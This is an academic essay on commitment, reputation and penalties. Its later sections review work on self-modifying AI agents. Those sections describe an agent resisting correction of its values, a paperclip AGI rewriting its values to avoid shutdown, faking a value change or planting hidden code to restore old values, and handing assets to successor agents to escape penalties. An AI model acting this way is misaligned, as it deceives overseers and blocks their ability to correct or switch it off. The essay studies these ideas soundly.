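The discussion so far assumes that partners know for certain whether the agent kept its word. Often they see only a result that depends partly on luck. A builder, for example, can finish late because of idleness or because of rain. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that in such cases, under fairly general conditions, an ordinary agent cannot pass for a steadfast one forever.

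The reason is that a very good name protects its owner from suspicion. Suppose a steadfast builder finishes late one time in ten and a careless one four times in ten. A client who is 99 per cent sure that the builder is steadfast will still be 96 per cent sure after one late job. A client who was 50 per cent sure will drop to 20 per cent. The builder with the better name loses less by slacking once, so he has more reason to slack. But if he keeps doing it, late jobs become too frequent for rain to explain, and clients eventually work out that he isn't steadfast.

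Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's result concerns the very long run. It is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's because a patient agent may benefit from its reputation for a long time before losing it. If someone relies on reputation to enforce a plan, though, the penalty may be weakest when their reputation is best.

In Pei's model, buyers see what all earlier buyers chose but only a limited number of the seller's past actions, as when a shopper can ask just a few friends about a product. In his example, a seller earns 2 by supplying high quality to a buyer who trusts him and 3 by supplying low quality. If the buyer does not trust him, he earns nothing with low quality and loses 1 with high quality.

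This setting has equilibria in which reputation does the seller no good, however patient he is and however many of his past actions each buyer can see, as long as no buyer can see all of them. The market starts in a phase of distrust. After seeing high quality, the next buyer trusts the seller with some small probability, and once one buyer has trusted him, later buyers do too. A patient seller is willing to supply high quality even for a very small chance of gaining that trust, so buyers can respond to good behaviour very slowly without discouraging him. Buyers do eventually trust him, but it takes so long that his losses by then cancel the value of their trust.

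Pei claims only that some markets can end up like this. He offers it as a possible explanation for why buyers in some developing-country markets, such as those for malaria drugs and milk powder, persistently expect low quality. In his model, an inspector who checks a small fraction of products can restore the seller's incentive by certifying the good ones, provided that nobody can forge the certificate or attach it to a bad product. Only exposing the bad ones does not restore the incentive. An agent that wants its reputation to bind it may therefore need a way to prove that it kept its word, as well as partners who hear when it did not.

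### Exclusion that does not hurt

In the formula, v is the difference between what trusted partners offer and the best the agent could get without them. Suppose it could get the same service from strangers by paying 2 more per period. It would then lose 2 per period instead of 10 if its partners stopped trusting it. At d = 0.9, a permanent loss comes to 18, so a gain of 40 is again worth taking.

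Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989) that the threat of losing its reputation is not enough to make a country repay its foreign debts. A common explanation of why countries repay is that a country in default could not borrow again when it needed to, for instance after a bad harvest. But a country that owes a lot can stop paying and put the money it would have sent to its creditors into foreign assets that pay out in bad years. From then on it has the same protection as before, with money left over. Lenders can foresee this, so they will not lend on the strength of reputation alone.

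The argument assumes that a defaulting country can still save and buy insurance abroad at fair prices, from institutions that honour their contracts with it. It also assumes that creditors can only refuse credit, and can't impose direct sanctions such as seizing the country's assets or obstructing its trade. If foreign banks turned away the country's deposits, or courts handed them to the creditors, default would still hurt the country. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to countries must rest on direct sanctions, and therefore on creditors' legal rights.

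Few agents can replace everything that trust gives them. A person who breaks a promise to friends cannot use what they gained to buy the same friendship elsewhere. Bulow and Rogoff's argument is therefore the biggest problem for reputational penalties when the agent wants trust only for the money it brings.

### A name that can be dropped

A bad record harms an agent only if people can connect it with that agent. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when they cannot. On many websites a user can open a new account for free, so someone who has cheated under one name can come back under another.

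The community can defend itself by distrusting all newcomers until they have proved themselves. In the example with a gain of 40, six periods of distrust would be enough to deter cheating, because a cheat who changed names would have to go through them again. But honest newcomers would have to go through them too, and this waste is the social cost in the title. A fee for each new name would also deter cheats, though it would shut out honest people who could not afford it. Friedman and Resnick suggested a name that each person can obtain only once. A trusted intermediary would issue it without revealing who the person was, so people could stay anonymous but could not start again under a new name.

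In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) consider two problems together. An agent can easily take a new name, and a better reputation brings it more business and so more to steal. They mainly apply this to AI agents that sell services over a blockchain. Under one proposed standard, ERC-8004, each agent has a public record of feedback and a token that identifies it within the system. The token doesn't tie the agent to any legally accountable person or company, and whoever controls the agent can abandon that identity and create another.

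### Reputation as a temptation

Gatta and colleagues model a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is the average rating people give the agent, and the maturity is how much recent evidence lies behind that rating. An agent needs both to attract business. In the version the researchers solved by computer, the volume of business is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.9 attracts a volume of 0.9, while one with the same level but a maturity of 0.04 attracts about 0.19.

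In each period the agent chooses between honest work, which earns a fee on the volume it handles, and theft. It also decides how much effort to put into quality, which costs it something now and improves its rating later. If it steals, it keeps a much larger share of the volume, then pays a fixed cost and starts again under a new name with almost no reputation. In most of the computer runs, the fee is 6 per cent of volume, the agent can steal 70 per cent, the fixed cost is 0.05 and the volume under a new name is 0.01.

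The choice is easiest to calculate in a limiting case that Gatta and colleagues use, where reputations barely change between periods unless the agent steals. Suppose the agent gives the next period a weight of 0.9. An agent with a volume of 0.3 stays honest, because it can earn 0.018 per period honestly, worth 0.18 in all. If it stole, it would get 0.21, pay 0.05 and have a new name worth about 0.005, for a total of roughly 0.165. An agent with a better reputation and a volume of 0.8 steals, because theft is worth about 0.515 and honesty 0.48.

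The gain from stealing and the value of honest fees both grow with the agent's reputation. Each additional unit of volume adds 0.7 to what the agent can steal at once, and 0.06/(1 − 0.9), or 0.6, to the value of its honest fees. The gain from stealing grows faster, so at these values the agent turns dishonest once its volume passes about 0.45. If the weight on the next period is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the honest fees are worth 1.2 per unit, and a better reputation makes the agent less tempted to steal. A larger v always strengthened the penalty in the earlier formula because the gain from deviating stayed at 40, but it may not help when that gain grows with reputation.

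If an agent can keep its old name after a theft and lose only part of its rating, its long record continues to attract business. Gatta and colleagues show that, other things equal, this makes theft more attractive than if the agent had to start again from nothing. The computer runs generally support this. Forcing a thief to take a new name is therefore harsher than letting it trade under the old one, provided that a new name starts with very little trust.

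Staking adds an outside penalty like those in the previous section. The market requires the agent to deposit a fraction of the volume it handles, and confiscates the deposit if the agent steals. In the limiting case, suppose the stake is a tenth of the volume and locking money up costs the agent 3 per cent of the stake per period. For the agent with a volume of 0.8, theft is now worth about 0.435 and honesty 0.456. At these values, this fairly small stake keeps an agent of any reputation honest.

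The stake also costs honest agents money, because they can't use the funds while they are locked up. In the example, this cost reduced the value of honesty from 0.48 to 0.456. If locking up money is expensive enough (more than 10 per cent per period in this example), raising the stake can make theft relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that this does not turn honest agents into thieves in the limiting case, as long as honest work remains profitable. They leave open what happens when the stake is so large that honest work is unprofitable.

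A stake can also lower the quality of the agent's work. It makes each unit of business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to work for a better rating. Gatta and colleagues show that raising the stake does not increase the effort of an agent that never steals, and may reduce it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, and suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets that the agent could not have used profitably elsewhere.

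These results come from a model whose parameter values are not based on data. The model leaves out bad luck, so theft always damages the agent's standing and an honest agent never looks like a thief. It also leaves out agents that run several names at once and use them to praise each other. Both omissions probably make reputation look more reliable than it would be in a real market.

### Audiences and changes of mind

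The runner with the stress fracture may lose her deposit, but her friends may well think no less of her. A reputational penalty depends on the judgment of people who can take reasons into account. Political scientists have studied how people do this when a leader backs down from a threat, and they call the political damage the leader suffers at home an audience cost.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test whether leaders lose public approval when they back down from a threat. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis abroad. In some versions the president threatened to use force and then did nothing, and in others he stayed out from the start. The outcome abroad was the same, so any difference in approval came from the broken threat. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the threat, under a wide range of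 conditions. Their disapproval was stronger when he had escalated further before backing down.

Such a cost exists, but it may be too small to bind anyone. A leader compares it with the cost of going to war, which is g here. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz did not make this comparison, and describes two further survey experiments that measured a president's approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Answers about an imaginary president may also differ from what voters do years later, when they have other things to judge a real president by.

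In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz added the later self's reasons to this kind of experiment. Respondents who read that the president had backed down because of new information about the situation punished him significantly less. The public evidently distinguishes a broken commitment from a reasonable change of mind, at least when the survey supplies the reason.

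*Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) offers a theory that would explain such leniency. It traces audience costs to citizens' ability to punish leaders for policies the citizens would not want if they knew what the leader knows. On this view, well-informed citizens would not punish a leader who backs down for a good reason. But citizens learn about a policy's quality from politicians, who have reasons to mislead them, and from media that may be inaccurate or biased.

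If an audience accepts excuses, a later self that simply wants to get out will make one. If its good name is worth 90 and it would gain 40 by breaking the plan, the plan is safe only if people detect a false excuse at least four times in nine. Stricter people will also reject some true excuses. Reputation therefore allows for new information only as far as the audience can check it. Friends can check a runner's X-ray more easily than citizens can check their country's secret intelligence reports.

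### Bad reputation

When the audience cannot check an agent's reason for acting, concern for reputation can make an honest agent do the wrong thing. *Bad Reputation* (2003), by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, shows how with the example of a car mechanic. Some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up, and motorists cannot tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists see what repairs a mechanic did for earlier customers, but never find out which repairs those cars needed.

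Suppose half of all cars need a new engine, and motorists start with a 10 per cent suspicion that the mechanic is bad. Even if a good mechanic always does the right repair, each new engine he fits makes him look worse, because a bad mechanic would fit one every time. Suspicion rises to 18 per cent after one new engine and to 64 per cent after four in a row. If the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist and the wrong one is a loss of 2, motorists stop coming once their suspicion passes two-thirds, which would happen after a fifth new engine in a row.

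Suppose a good mechanic has fitted four engines in a row and the next car really does need one. If he fits it, he will never have another customer. If he cares enough about future business, he does a useless tune-up instead. But motorists can work this out, and a good mechanic who always does a tune-up is no better for them than a bad one who always fits an engine, since each is wrong half the time. So they already stay away at 64 per cent. A mechanic who has fitted three engines is then in the same position, one engine away from losing all his customers, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to a mechanic with no record. As the good mechanic becomes more patient, his expected earnings fall towards zero, even if motorists had very little suspicion at the start.

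In most models of reputation, patience keeps an agent honest, but here it causes the harm. The right action for the mechanic is also what a bad mechanic would do. The runner is in a similar position if she has announced her resolution to people who expect most resolutions to fail. Stopping is the right response to a fracture, but it is also what people without willpower do, and if nobody will look at her X-ray, she may keep running on the fracture to protect her reputation. A deposit with no exceptions would also push her to keep running, but by stopping she would lose a fixed sum, which she can weigh against the injury.

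The collapse happens only under special conditions. Pei notes that in models of this type the other party can decline to enter the relationship, and that declining cuts off the flow of information. A mechanic without customers cannot show that he is good. Ely and Välimäki also found that the loss can be avoided when the customer has a long-term interest as well. A fleet owner who brings in cars every week has a reason to keep sending the mechanic work even after he has replaced several engines in a row, because what the owner learns about him will be useful later. So an agent that wants to use reputation to bind itself, and still be free to respond to new facts, would do better to rely on a few people who will keep dealing with it than on many strangers.

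### Telling someone about a personal goal

People often tell others about a diet or an exercise plan, hoping embarrassment will hold them to it. Savani (2018), in *The Effects of a Commitment Device on Health Outcomes*, cites a study by Nyer and Dellande in which people lost more weight when their goals went up on a gym noticeboard. Her own trial used a more private form of announcement and produced the opposite result.

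She recruited 364 clients of a British weight-loss website that charged about £5 a month. She asked 118 of them, chosen at random, to name a "coach", meaning a friend or relative who knew about their goal and whom she could contact after four weeks to verify their progress. She refunded a month's fee to another 101, to test whether paying the fee was itself a form of commitment, and 145 carried on as usual. Only 41 per cent of those she asked named a coach. Among those who gave a reason for refusing, 29 per cent did not want to share their goal with anyone else.

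After twelve weeks, the comparison group, which carried on as usual, had lost an average of 2.2 per cent of their weight, and the group Savani asked to name a coach had lost 1.1 per cent. After she adjusted for starting weight and other differences, the coach group weighed 1.5 kg more than the comparison group. The refund made little difference.

The result is weaker than it sounds because clients reported their own weight and 55 per cent gave no reading at twelve weeks, leaving 104 people in the adjusted comparison. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if coaches had no effect. Savani found no sign that one group had dropped out more than another, and her checks for the missing readings pointed the same way. But her registry entry, *Commitment Devices for Weight Loss*, dates from 2017, after the trial ended in February 2014, so it cannot show that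 she chose this analysis beforehand.

The coaches could not have imposed much of a penalty. Just over half said they had been actively involved, and three did not know anyone had named them. Even among the active ones, almost half were unsure whether the person had met the target. In the condition g ≤ pL, the chance of discovery, p, was low, and the loss, L, may also have been small, since it was only a friend's disappointment.

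A weak penalty would explain why coaches did no good, but not why they did harm. Savani argues that if weakness were the only problem, clients who named a coach should have benefited, but she estimates that they ended up 4.4 kg heavier. She gets that estimate by attributing the whole difference between the groups to the minority who named a coach, so it is not separate evidence. She also considered whether clients had relied on their coach instead of the website, but those who named one used the calorie counter as often as those who refused. Her remaining suggestion, which she calls speculative, is that adding another commitment to an already difficult goal left people feeling overloaded.

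In another of her trials, people signed a contract with themselves, without an audience. According to Policy & Politics' *Why nudges fail and other puzzles* (2021), 77 per cent of those who signed finished their weight-loss course, against 69 per cent of the comparison group, although they did not lose more weight. Most reputation models describe people who are judged by those whose trust they need to earn a living. Neither trial tested that situation, and dieters who fail in front of a friend usually keep the friendship.

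## What changes when the agent can rewrite itself

An agent that can edit its own values could stop minding a penalty and then break its plan without regret. But in most cases, its initial values give it no reason to make that edit.

### Judging a change by present values

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because an agent can judge a proposed change to its values only by the values it already has. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagined an arsonist suggesting to an agent that loves books that it should want to burn them. The agent would enjoy the fires after the change, but it turns the suggestion down because it foresees burned books, which it now hates.

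The same test sometimes favours a change, because refusing it would be worse by the agent's current values. According to *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. But a system facing shutdown might accept new goals if that were the only way to keep pursuing some of its old ones, and a very poor system might even accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products.

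### Which agents protect their values

Not every agent applies this test. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* gives the example of a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. The program finds a bug that lets it type a command that sets its utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of its actions.

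A "hedonistic" agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command because every position will then get the maximum score, and the paper proves that no other policy rates higher by this agent's calculation. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present utility function but does not account for how an edit will change its later actions. It expects to play the same moves with or without the command, so it is indifferent and may make a ruinous edit by accident. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present utility function, but it foresees the effect on its play. It does not type the command, because a later self guaranteed the maximum score would have no reason to win.

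The paper's main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the agent's original utility function. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* had reached a similar result by assuming that an agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The later theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers an agent that chooses at random between equally good options.

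Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for commitment. The first is that the agent discounts at a constant rate, so its earlier and later selves agree. Strotz's inconsistent planner violates this assumption. On day 0, a person who weights rewards by 1/(1 + d) would edit their later self to wait for the larger reward, but on day 30 the same person would refuse the edit. The second assumption is that what the agent observes cannot depend on what it has done to its own values. This excludes cases where other people inspect those values and treat the agent differently as a result, although their reaction may be the agent's best reason to change.

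### Penalties that survive an edit

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* does not apply its theorem to penalties, so what follows is an inference from the rule about present values. In the running example, the later self would gain 40 by breaking the plan but would have a 0.8 chance of losing 60, an expected penalty of 48. Suppose the penalty is money and the later self's values are intact. Breaking the plan is then worth 40 − 48 = −8, so the later self keeps it.

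If the agent first makes itself indifferent to money and then breaks the plan, the outcomes are the same as if it had broken the plan without the edit. It gets what it wanted, and four times in five it loses the money. The edited agent would count this as a gain of 40. But the agent deciding whether to make the edit still cares about money and values the result at −8, so it has no reason to make the edit. Caring somewhat less about money would be enough to make a later self break the plan, but the present self has no more reason to become that later self than to break the plan directly.

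Editing itself to stop caring about money would probably be worse for the agent than a plain breach, because it would go on to waste its money. Most agents also want money as a means to something else. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips wants money to buy wire. Wire would cost just as much after the edit, so an agent that wasted its money would end up with fewer paperclips.

Impatience doesn't change this argument. Collins's smoker counts a loss of 5 next month as a loss of 2.5 today. If he could edit himself to ignore the loss, the result would still be a loss of 2.5 by his present values.

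A penalty that consists only of a feeling is different, because the agent may be able to remove the feeling. Suppose the only consequence of a breach is that the later self would probably feel ashamed, and that it rates this prospect at −48. If it can remove its capacity for shame, it can avoid that outcome, so the breach is worth the full 40, minus any loss from the edit itself. By its present values, it approves of the edit for the same reason that a patient approves of an anaesthetic.

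Removing the shame works only if the feeling itself is what the agent wants to avoid. If the agent cares about not letting a friend down, removing the shame doesn't help, because it will still have let the friend down. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) draws a related distinction. It describes an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, with an internal meter that records its progress towards some goal. If the AGI tampers with the meter instead of pursuing the goal, the paper argues, then it wanted a high reading all along, and its designers were wrong about what it wanted.

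Many penalties combine a material loss with a feeling. Suppose that 45 of the 60 is money and 15 is shame at losing it. With a 0.8 chance of punishment, the expected penalty is 36 in money plus 12 in shame, for a total of 48, which outweighs the gain of 40 from breaking the plan. If the agent removes the shame, it comes out 4 ahead by breaking the plan. An earlier self that expects its later self to be able to edit its feelings should therefore count only the money and raise it to at least 50.

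All this applies to realistic agents. Once a hedonistic agent has found the command that gives every outcome the highest score, neither penalties nor rewards can influence it. An ignorant agent has no motive to modify itself to escape a penalty, but it might stop caring about the penalty by accident.

### When the values have already changed

An agent's values can also change for reasons unrelated to the penalty. The agent might make a mistake while improving its code, or somebody else might reprogram it. It then judges the plan and the penalty by its new values. If Collins had come to admire the National Rifle Association after staking his $500, he would still have minded losing the money, but he would no longer have minded the NRA getting it.

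A realistic agent tries to prevent changes to its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* notes that it will resist correction even if its designers gave it the wrong one. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

A realistic agent may also accept a change that happens to free its later self from the plan. Suppose a marketer offers it a payment worth 30 to adopt new values, and those values would make it stop caring about the money it had staked and break the plan. By its present values the breach is worth −8, so the whole offer is worth 22 and the agent accepts. To prevent this, the penalty would have to be at least 87.5 instead of 50.

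The earlier self can partly protect itself by choosing a stake that its later self is likely to value. In his talk, Omohundro argued that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. A stake in such resources, or in money that buys them, should therefore matter even to a later self with quite different values. A family album stops working as a hostage if the owner stops caring about the family, while a gold watch can still be sold. But a dishonest holder also has more reason to keep the watch than the album, so an agent that expects its values to change has to weigh that risk against the risk that it will stop caring about the stake.

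### A successor that the penalty does not reach

The rule about present values does not protect a penalty from an agent that hands its affairs to a successor with the same values. Suppose a contract fines an agent for selling its fuel reserve before winter but does not mention successors. The agent builds a successor, transfers its fuel and money to the successor, and lets the successor sell the fuel. The successor gains 40, nobody has broken the contract, and the result is good by the original agent's values. Omohundro thought that a system designed with a revulsion against changing its own code might similarly build proxy agents to run the forbidden computations.

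Whether an agent can escape a penalty by transferring its assets to a successor depends on the penalty's terms. A fine is easy to escape, because the agent that owes it may have nothing left after the transfer. If the agent has left a deposit with someone else, the holder still has the money, but can keep it only if the contract covers what the successor does. An agent that wants to keep its fuel until spring would therefore do better to stake the deposit on the fuel still being there than on its own promise not to sell. If the penalty is a loss of reputation, the successor can escape the bad record by taking a new name, as cheats do in online markets.

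*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. Some of these systems already create further agents to help them. Under the common law, an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the person it works for consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach that person. The agent is also responsible for what the subagent does. This responsibility would close the loophole as long as the first agent still exists and has something to lose. Kolt doubts that existing law can settle every question that artificial subagents raise.

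### Regaining trust by changing values

An agent may also want to change its values because of how people will respond to the change. Miller and colleagues open their article with a story about an AGI that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers begin to fear it and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would probably realise that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. The change is worthwhile by its original values, because an agent that only partly values paperclips but stays switched on will make more of them than one that is switched off.

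Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually want to change its utility function only under three conditions:

1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can observe its utility function at least in part.

They regard the first as probably necessary and sufficient by itself, but expect it to hold only where the other two do.

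The first condition can hold because other agents respond to what an agent values as well as to what it does. If they responded only to its actions, the agent could apparently keep its old values and just act as the new ones would require. In the paper's example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot someone unless that person's values change. Acting differently won't help, because the scanner shows the person's actual values. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem with a driver who can tell when he is lying.

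Reputation is a weaker penalty for an agent that can rewrite itself. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that promises someone a reward and then publicly breaks the promise. It could then change its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, and let future partners see the change. It therefore loses less by breaking its promise than an agent that cannot change itself, so others have less reason to expect that fear for its reputation will keep it honest.

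They give no figures, but the effect could be large. In the earlier example, the agent lost 90 from permanent distrust. Suppose it can edit itself after a breach without further loss, and the edit has some chance of restoring everyone's trust at once. If that chance is one half, the expected loss falls to 45, which still deters a breach worth 40. If it is two thirds, the expected loss falls to 30 and the agent breaks its word. The reputational penalty no longer deters the breach once the chance exceeds five ninths.

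Refusing to deal with any agent that had ever broken its word would mean turning away a reliable partner if its reform is real. It would be more sensible to trust only agents that have already made the change. Miller and colleagues expect that failing to make it would arouse suspicion. They compare the change to a spell that compels a person to tell the truth and that everyone can recognise. Someone who could cast it before a first date or a criminal trial, and chose not to, would seem less trustworthy than if the spell did not exist.

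That suspicion would sometimes be unfair, because an agent may refuse to make itself honest only because it needs to keep secrets. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if it doesn't know which it faces. An agent that could not lie would announce that its castle was strong if it was, so its silence would reveal a weak one, and it would lose the castle half the time. If losing the castle counts as a loss of 100 and a raid as a loss of 10, the honest agent loses 50 on average, while an agent known to be capable of lying loses only 10.

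An agent can edit itself to bargain harder as well as to keep promises. Schelling's house buyer relied on a bet that the seller could pay to have cancelled. An agent that made itself hate paying above its limit would need no such bet. But the seller may be able to edit itself in the same way. If two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and one visibly cannot bear to accept less than $80, the other will probably give way. If both have made themselves like that, they cannot agree and neither gets anything.

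### Tying later changes to earlier values

An agent can approve every edit in a series and still end up with values its original self would have hated. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an alliance between an agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. To make sure they can trust each other, both change their values to weight the two products equally. Each expects the alliance to produce more of what it originally wanted.

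They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With their shared values, the allies rate war at 20 and giving in at 200, so they give in. The agent that once wanted only paperclips has now agreed to two changes in its values and wants to get rid of paperclips.

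Miller and colleagues propose that the agent should have added a clause to its values when it joined the alliance. The clause would make it hate any later change that left it worse off by its original utility function. In the example, it would then refuse the third agent's demand, because by its original values 20 paperclips are better than none. In an earlier version of the article, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the agent would add similar protection for its second utility function when it moved to a third. If it did this every time, it would change its values only when every utility function it had ever had counted the change as an improvement.

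The clause works like a penalty built into the agent's own values, and it should stay in place because the agent judges changes by its present values. If removing the clause would expose the agent to changes that are bad by its original values, the clause makes the agent strongly averse to removing it.

But the clause could make the agent a worse ally. In the example, the agent that originally wanted thumbtacks would gladly have given in and received 400 of them, but its partner's refusal starts a war that leaves it with 20. Another difficulty, according to Miller and colleagues, is that the original self may prefer to leave some future changes easy, because it wants its later selves to serve its own values. A partner who cares about thumbtacks will not much trust an agent whose new fondness for them could disappear with its next edit.

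### Checking that a change is real

An agent gains most if others believe its values have changed when they haven't, because it benefits from their trust while still acting on its old values. In the paperclip story, the AGI considers pretending to change but decides that the programmers would be too likely to catch it. An agent could also change its values but leave behind a hidden program to restore the old ones later. The changed agent would not want them restored and might not remember planting the program, so it would have to use resources searching for it. Its partners would also worry that such a program existed. Miller and colleagues conclude that both the search and the partners' doubts make a change of values less worthwhile.

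Leskelä's survey, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers how AI systems might verify one another's commitments. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that such systems could read each other's source code. Leskelä considers this less plausible for systems produced by large-scale training, whose workings may be as hard to read as a brain's. A system might redesign itself to be easier to understand, but an inspector would still have to rule out that it had secretly arranged something in its surroundings beforehand.

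The systems could also jointly build a much more capable arbitrator, so that none of them could secretly bias it, and let it judge whether their commitments were sincere. The resources for this would have to come from what they gained by trusting each other, which, according to the survey, would probably not always be enough. It is also unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would need to be, since humans are far more capable than salamanders but cannot predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain.

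Simple automatic devices are easier to check than minds, but they cannot express complicated agreements. One reader of the survey came to believe that verifying an agent's network might be enough in some situations, if the agent committed in advance to using that network, for instance through a blockchain. The reader had previously thought such verification was of little practical use, because the agent could modify itself or build a successor.

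Reputation works better as a penalty when a change of values is harder to verify, because a disgraced agent is then less likely to convince anyone that it has reformed. Even so, according to the survey, a good record in small dealings is weak evidence about large ones if the stakes rise over time.

Threats may be harder to make believable than promises, because verification takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat has little reason to help prove it sincere. This counts against one of Omohundro's exceptions to his rule, in which an agent makes itself value revenge and shows its enemies that it has done so.

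### Penalties on existing AI agents

The AI agents that companies now sell may have nothing to lose, though work on self-modifying agents usually assumes that the agent does. Kolt considers the usual ways of enforcing an agent's duties, including dismissal, fines, imprisonment and loss of reputation. It is unclear how such sanctions would deter AI agents, which do not by default explicitly value money or freedom and may not be sensitive to what others think of them. Kolt quotes two other legal scholars, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." If sanctions do not matter to an agent, the loss L in the condition g ≤ pL could be zero even if the agent has never edited itself. Dismissing an agent by switching it off may also be expensive if it does important work, and a capable agent might resist.

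Omohundro's argument suggests that a fine can still matter to an agent that does not value money for its own sake, if the agent needs a budget to carry out its task. But the agent has to plan far enough ahead to see the connection, and the fine has to come out of resources it uses. If its user pays, the fine may not affect the agent's ability to carry out its task. The stakes that Gatta and colleagues propose for AI agents selling services also depend on the loss mattering to the agent, since their model assumes an agent that maximises its own income.

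Developers could try to make AI agents care about money or freedom so that penalties would work on them. Kolt warns that an agent with its own financial interests would have a reason to put them ahead of its user's, and that an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. The law of agency exists to control the first kind of conflict. Kolt adds that penalties often address the wrong problem, because AI agents frequently cause harm through incompetence. Threatening to fine a customer-service agent will not stop it from giving wrong information about a company's policy in an unfamiliar case.

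A penalty on the developer avoids some of these difficulties. Companies do care about money, and Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations. A developer that stands to lose from a penalty can also retrain an agent that breaks its agreements. The ability to rewrite an agent's values can therefore strengthen a penalty when someone other than the agent controls those values.

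## Commitment without outside penalties

An agent that could keep to a plan simply because it had adopted the plan would not need a deposit, court or audience to hold it to that plan. Many people seem able to do this at least sometimes. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping to a plan is rational when breaking it would leave the agent better off.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka isolated the problem in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it. A test will detect her intention at midnight, and if she passes, she will have the money hours before she is due to drink.

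She would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, drinking will bring her only the illness. She can foresee this at midnight, so she expects not to drink, and she cannot intend to do something she expects not to do. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same difficulty, except that his payment would at least benefit the driver.

An outside penalty would solve her problem. If she signed a contract to give the million away unless she drank, not drinking in the afternoon would lose her the money, so she could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka therefore ruled out outside incentives, along with tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the terms. He also assumed that the test is never wrong. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of real lie detectors at 70 to 80 per cent. At that accuracy, someone who only pretended to intend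 to drink would collect the money 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

### Keeping to a plan because one adopted it

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Strotz's consistent planner rejects any plan its later self would not want to follow. A resolute agent compares whole plans, adopts the best one it can, and treats having adopted it as a reason to carry it out. In the toxin puzzle, it intends to drink, collects the million, and drinks. The consistent planner rejects that plan, so it stays healthy but gets no money. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better than either outcome, but nobody can intend to drink while planning not to.

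The case for resolute choice is easier to accept when the earlier and later selves both gain from it. The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes someone deciding whether to attend a conference in a beautiful city. Beforehand, she most wants to go and work in the evenings. Her second choice is to stay at home, and her last is to go and spend her evenings enjoying the city. Once there, she will want to enjoy the city, but she will still think that going and working is better than not having come. If she expects to give in, she will stay at home, whereas a resolute agent will go and work, which both selves prefer to staying at home.

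In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out its plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a millionaire who is ill for a day is better off than someone who never formed the intention. So does paying Parfit's driver. Carrying out a failed threat does not, because someone who rams another car is worse off than if he had never made the threat. The test therefore supports keeping promises but not carrying out the ruinous threats that interested Schelling.

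Under Michael Bratman's no-regret condition, from *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), an agent should resist a temptation to deviate from a plan if, at the end, it would be glad to have kept to the plan and would regret having given in. The woman who drinks the toxin will spend the evening ill, with the same million she would have had anyway, and will wish she hadn't drunk it. So she should not drink, and because she knows this in advance, she cannot form the intention that would earn her the money. Paying the driver also fails the condition if the hitchhiker cares only about his own welfare.

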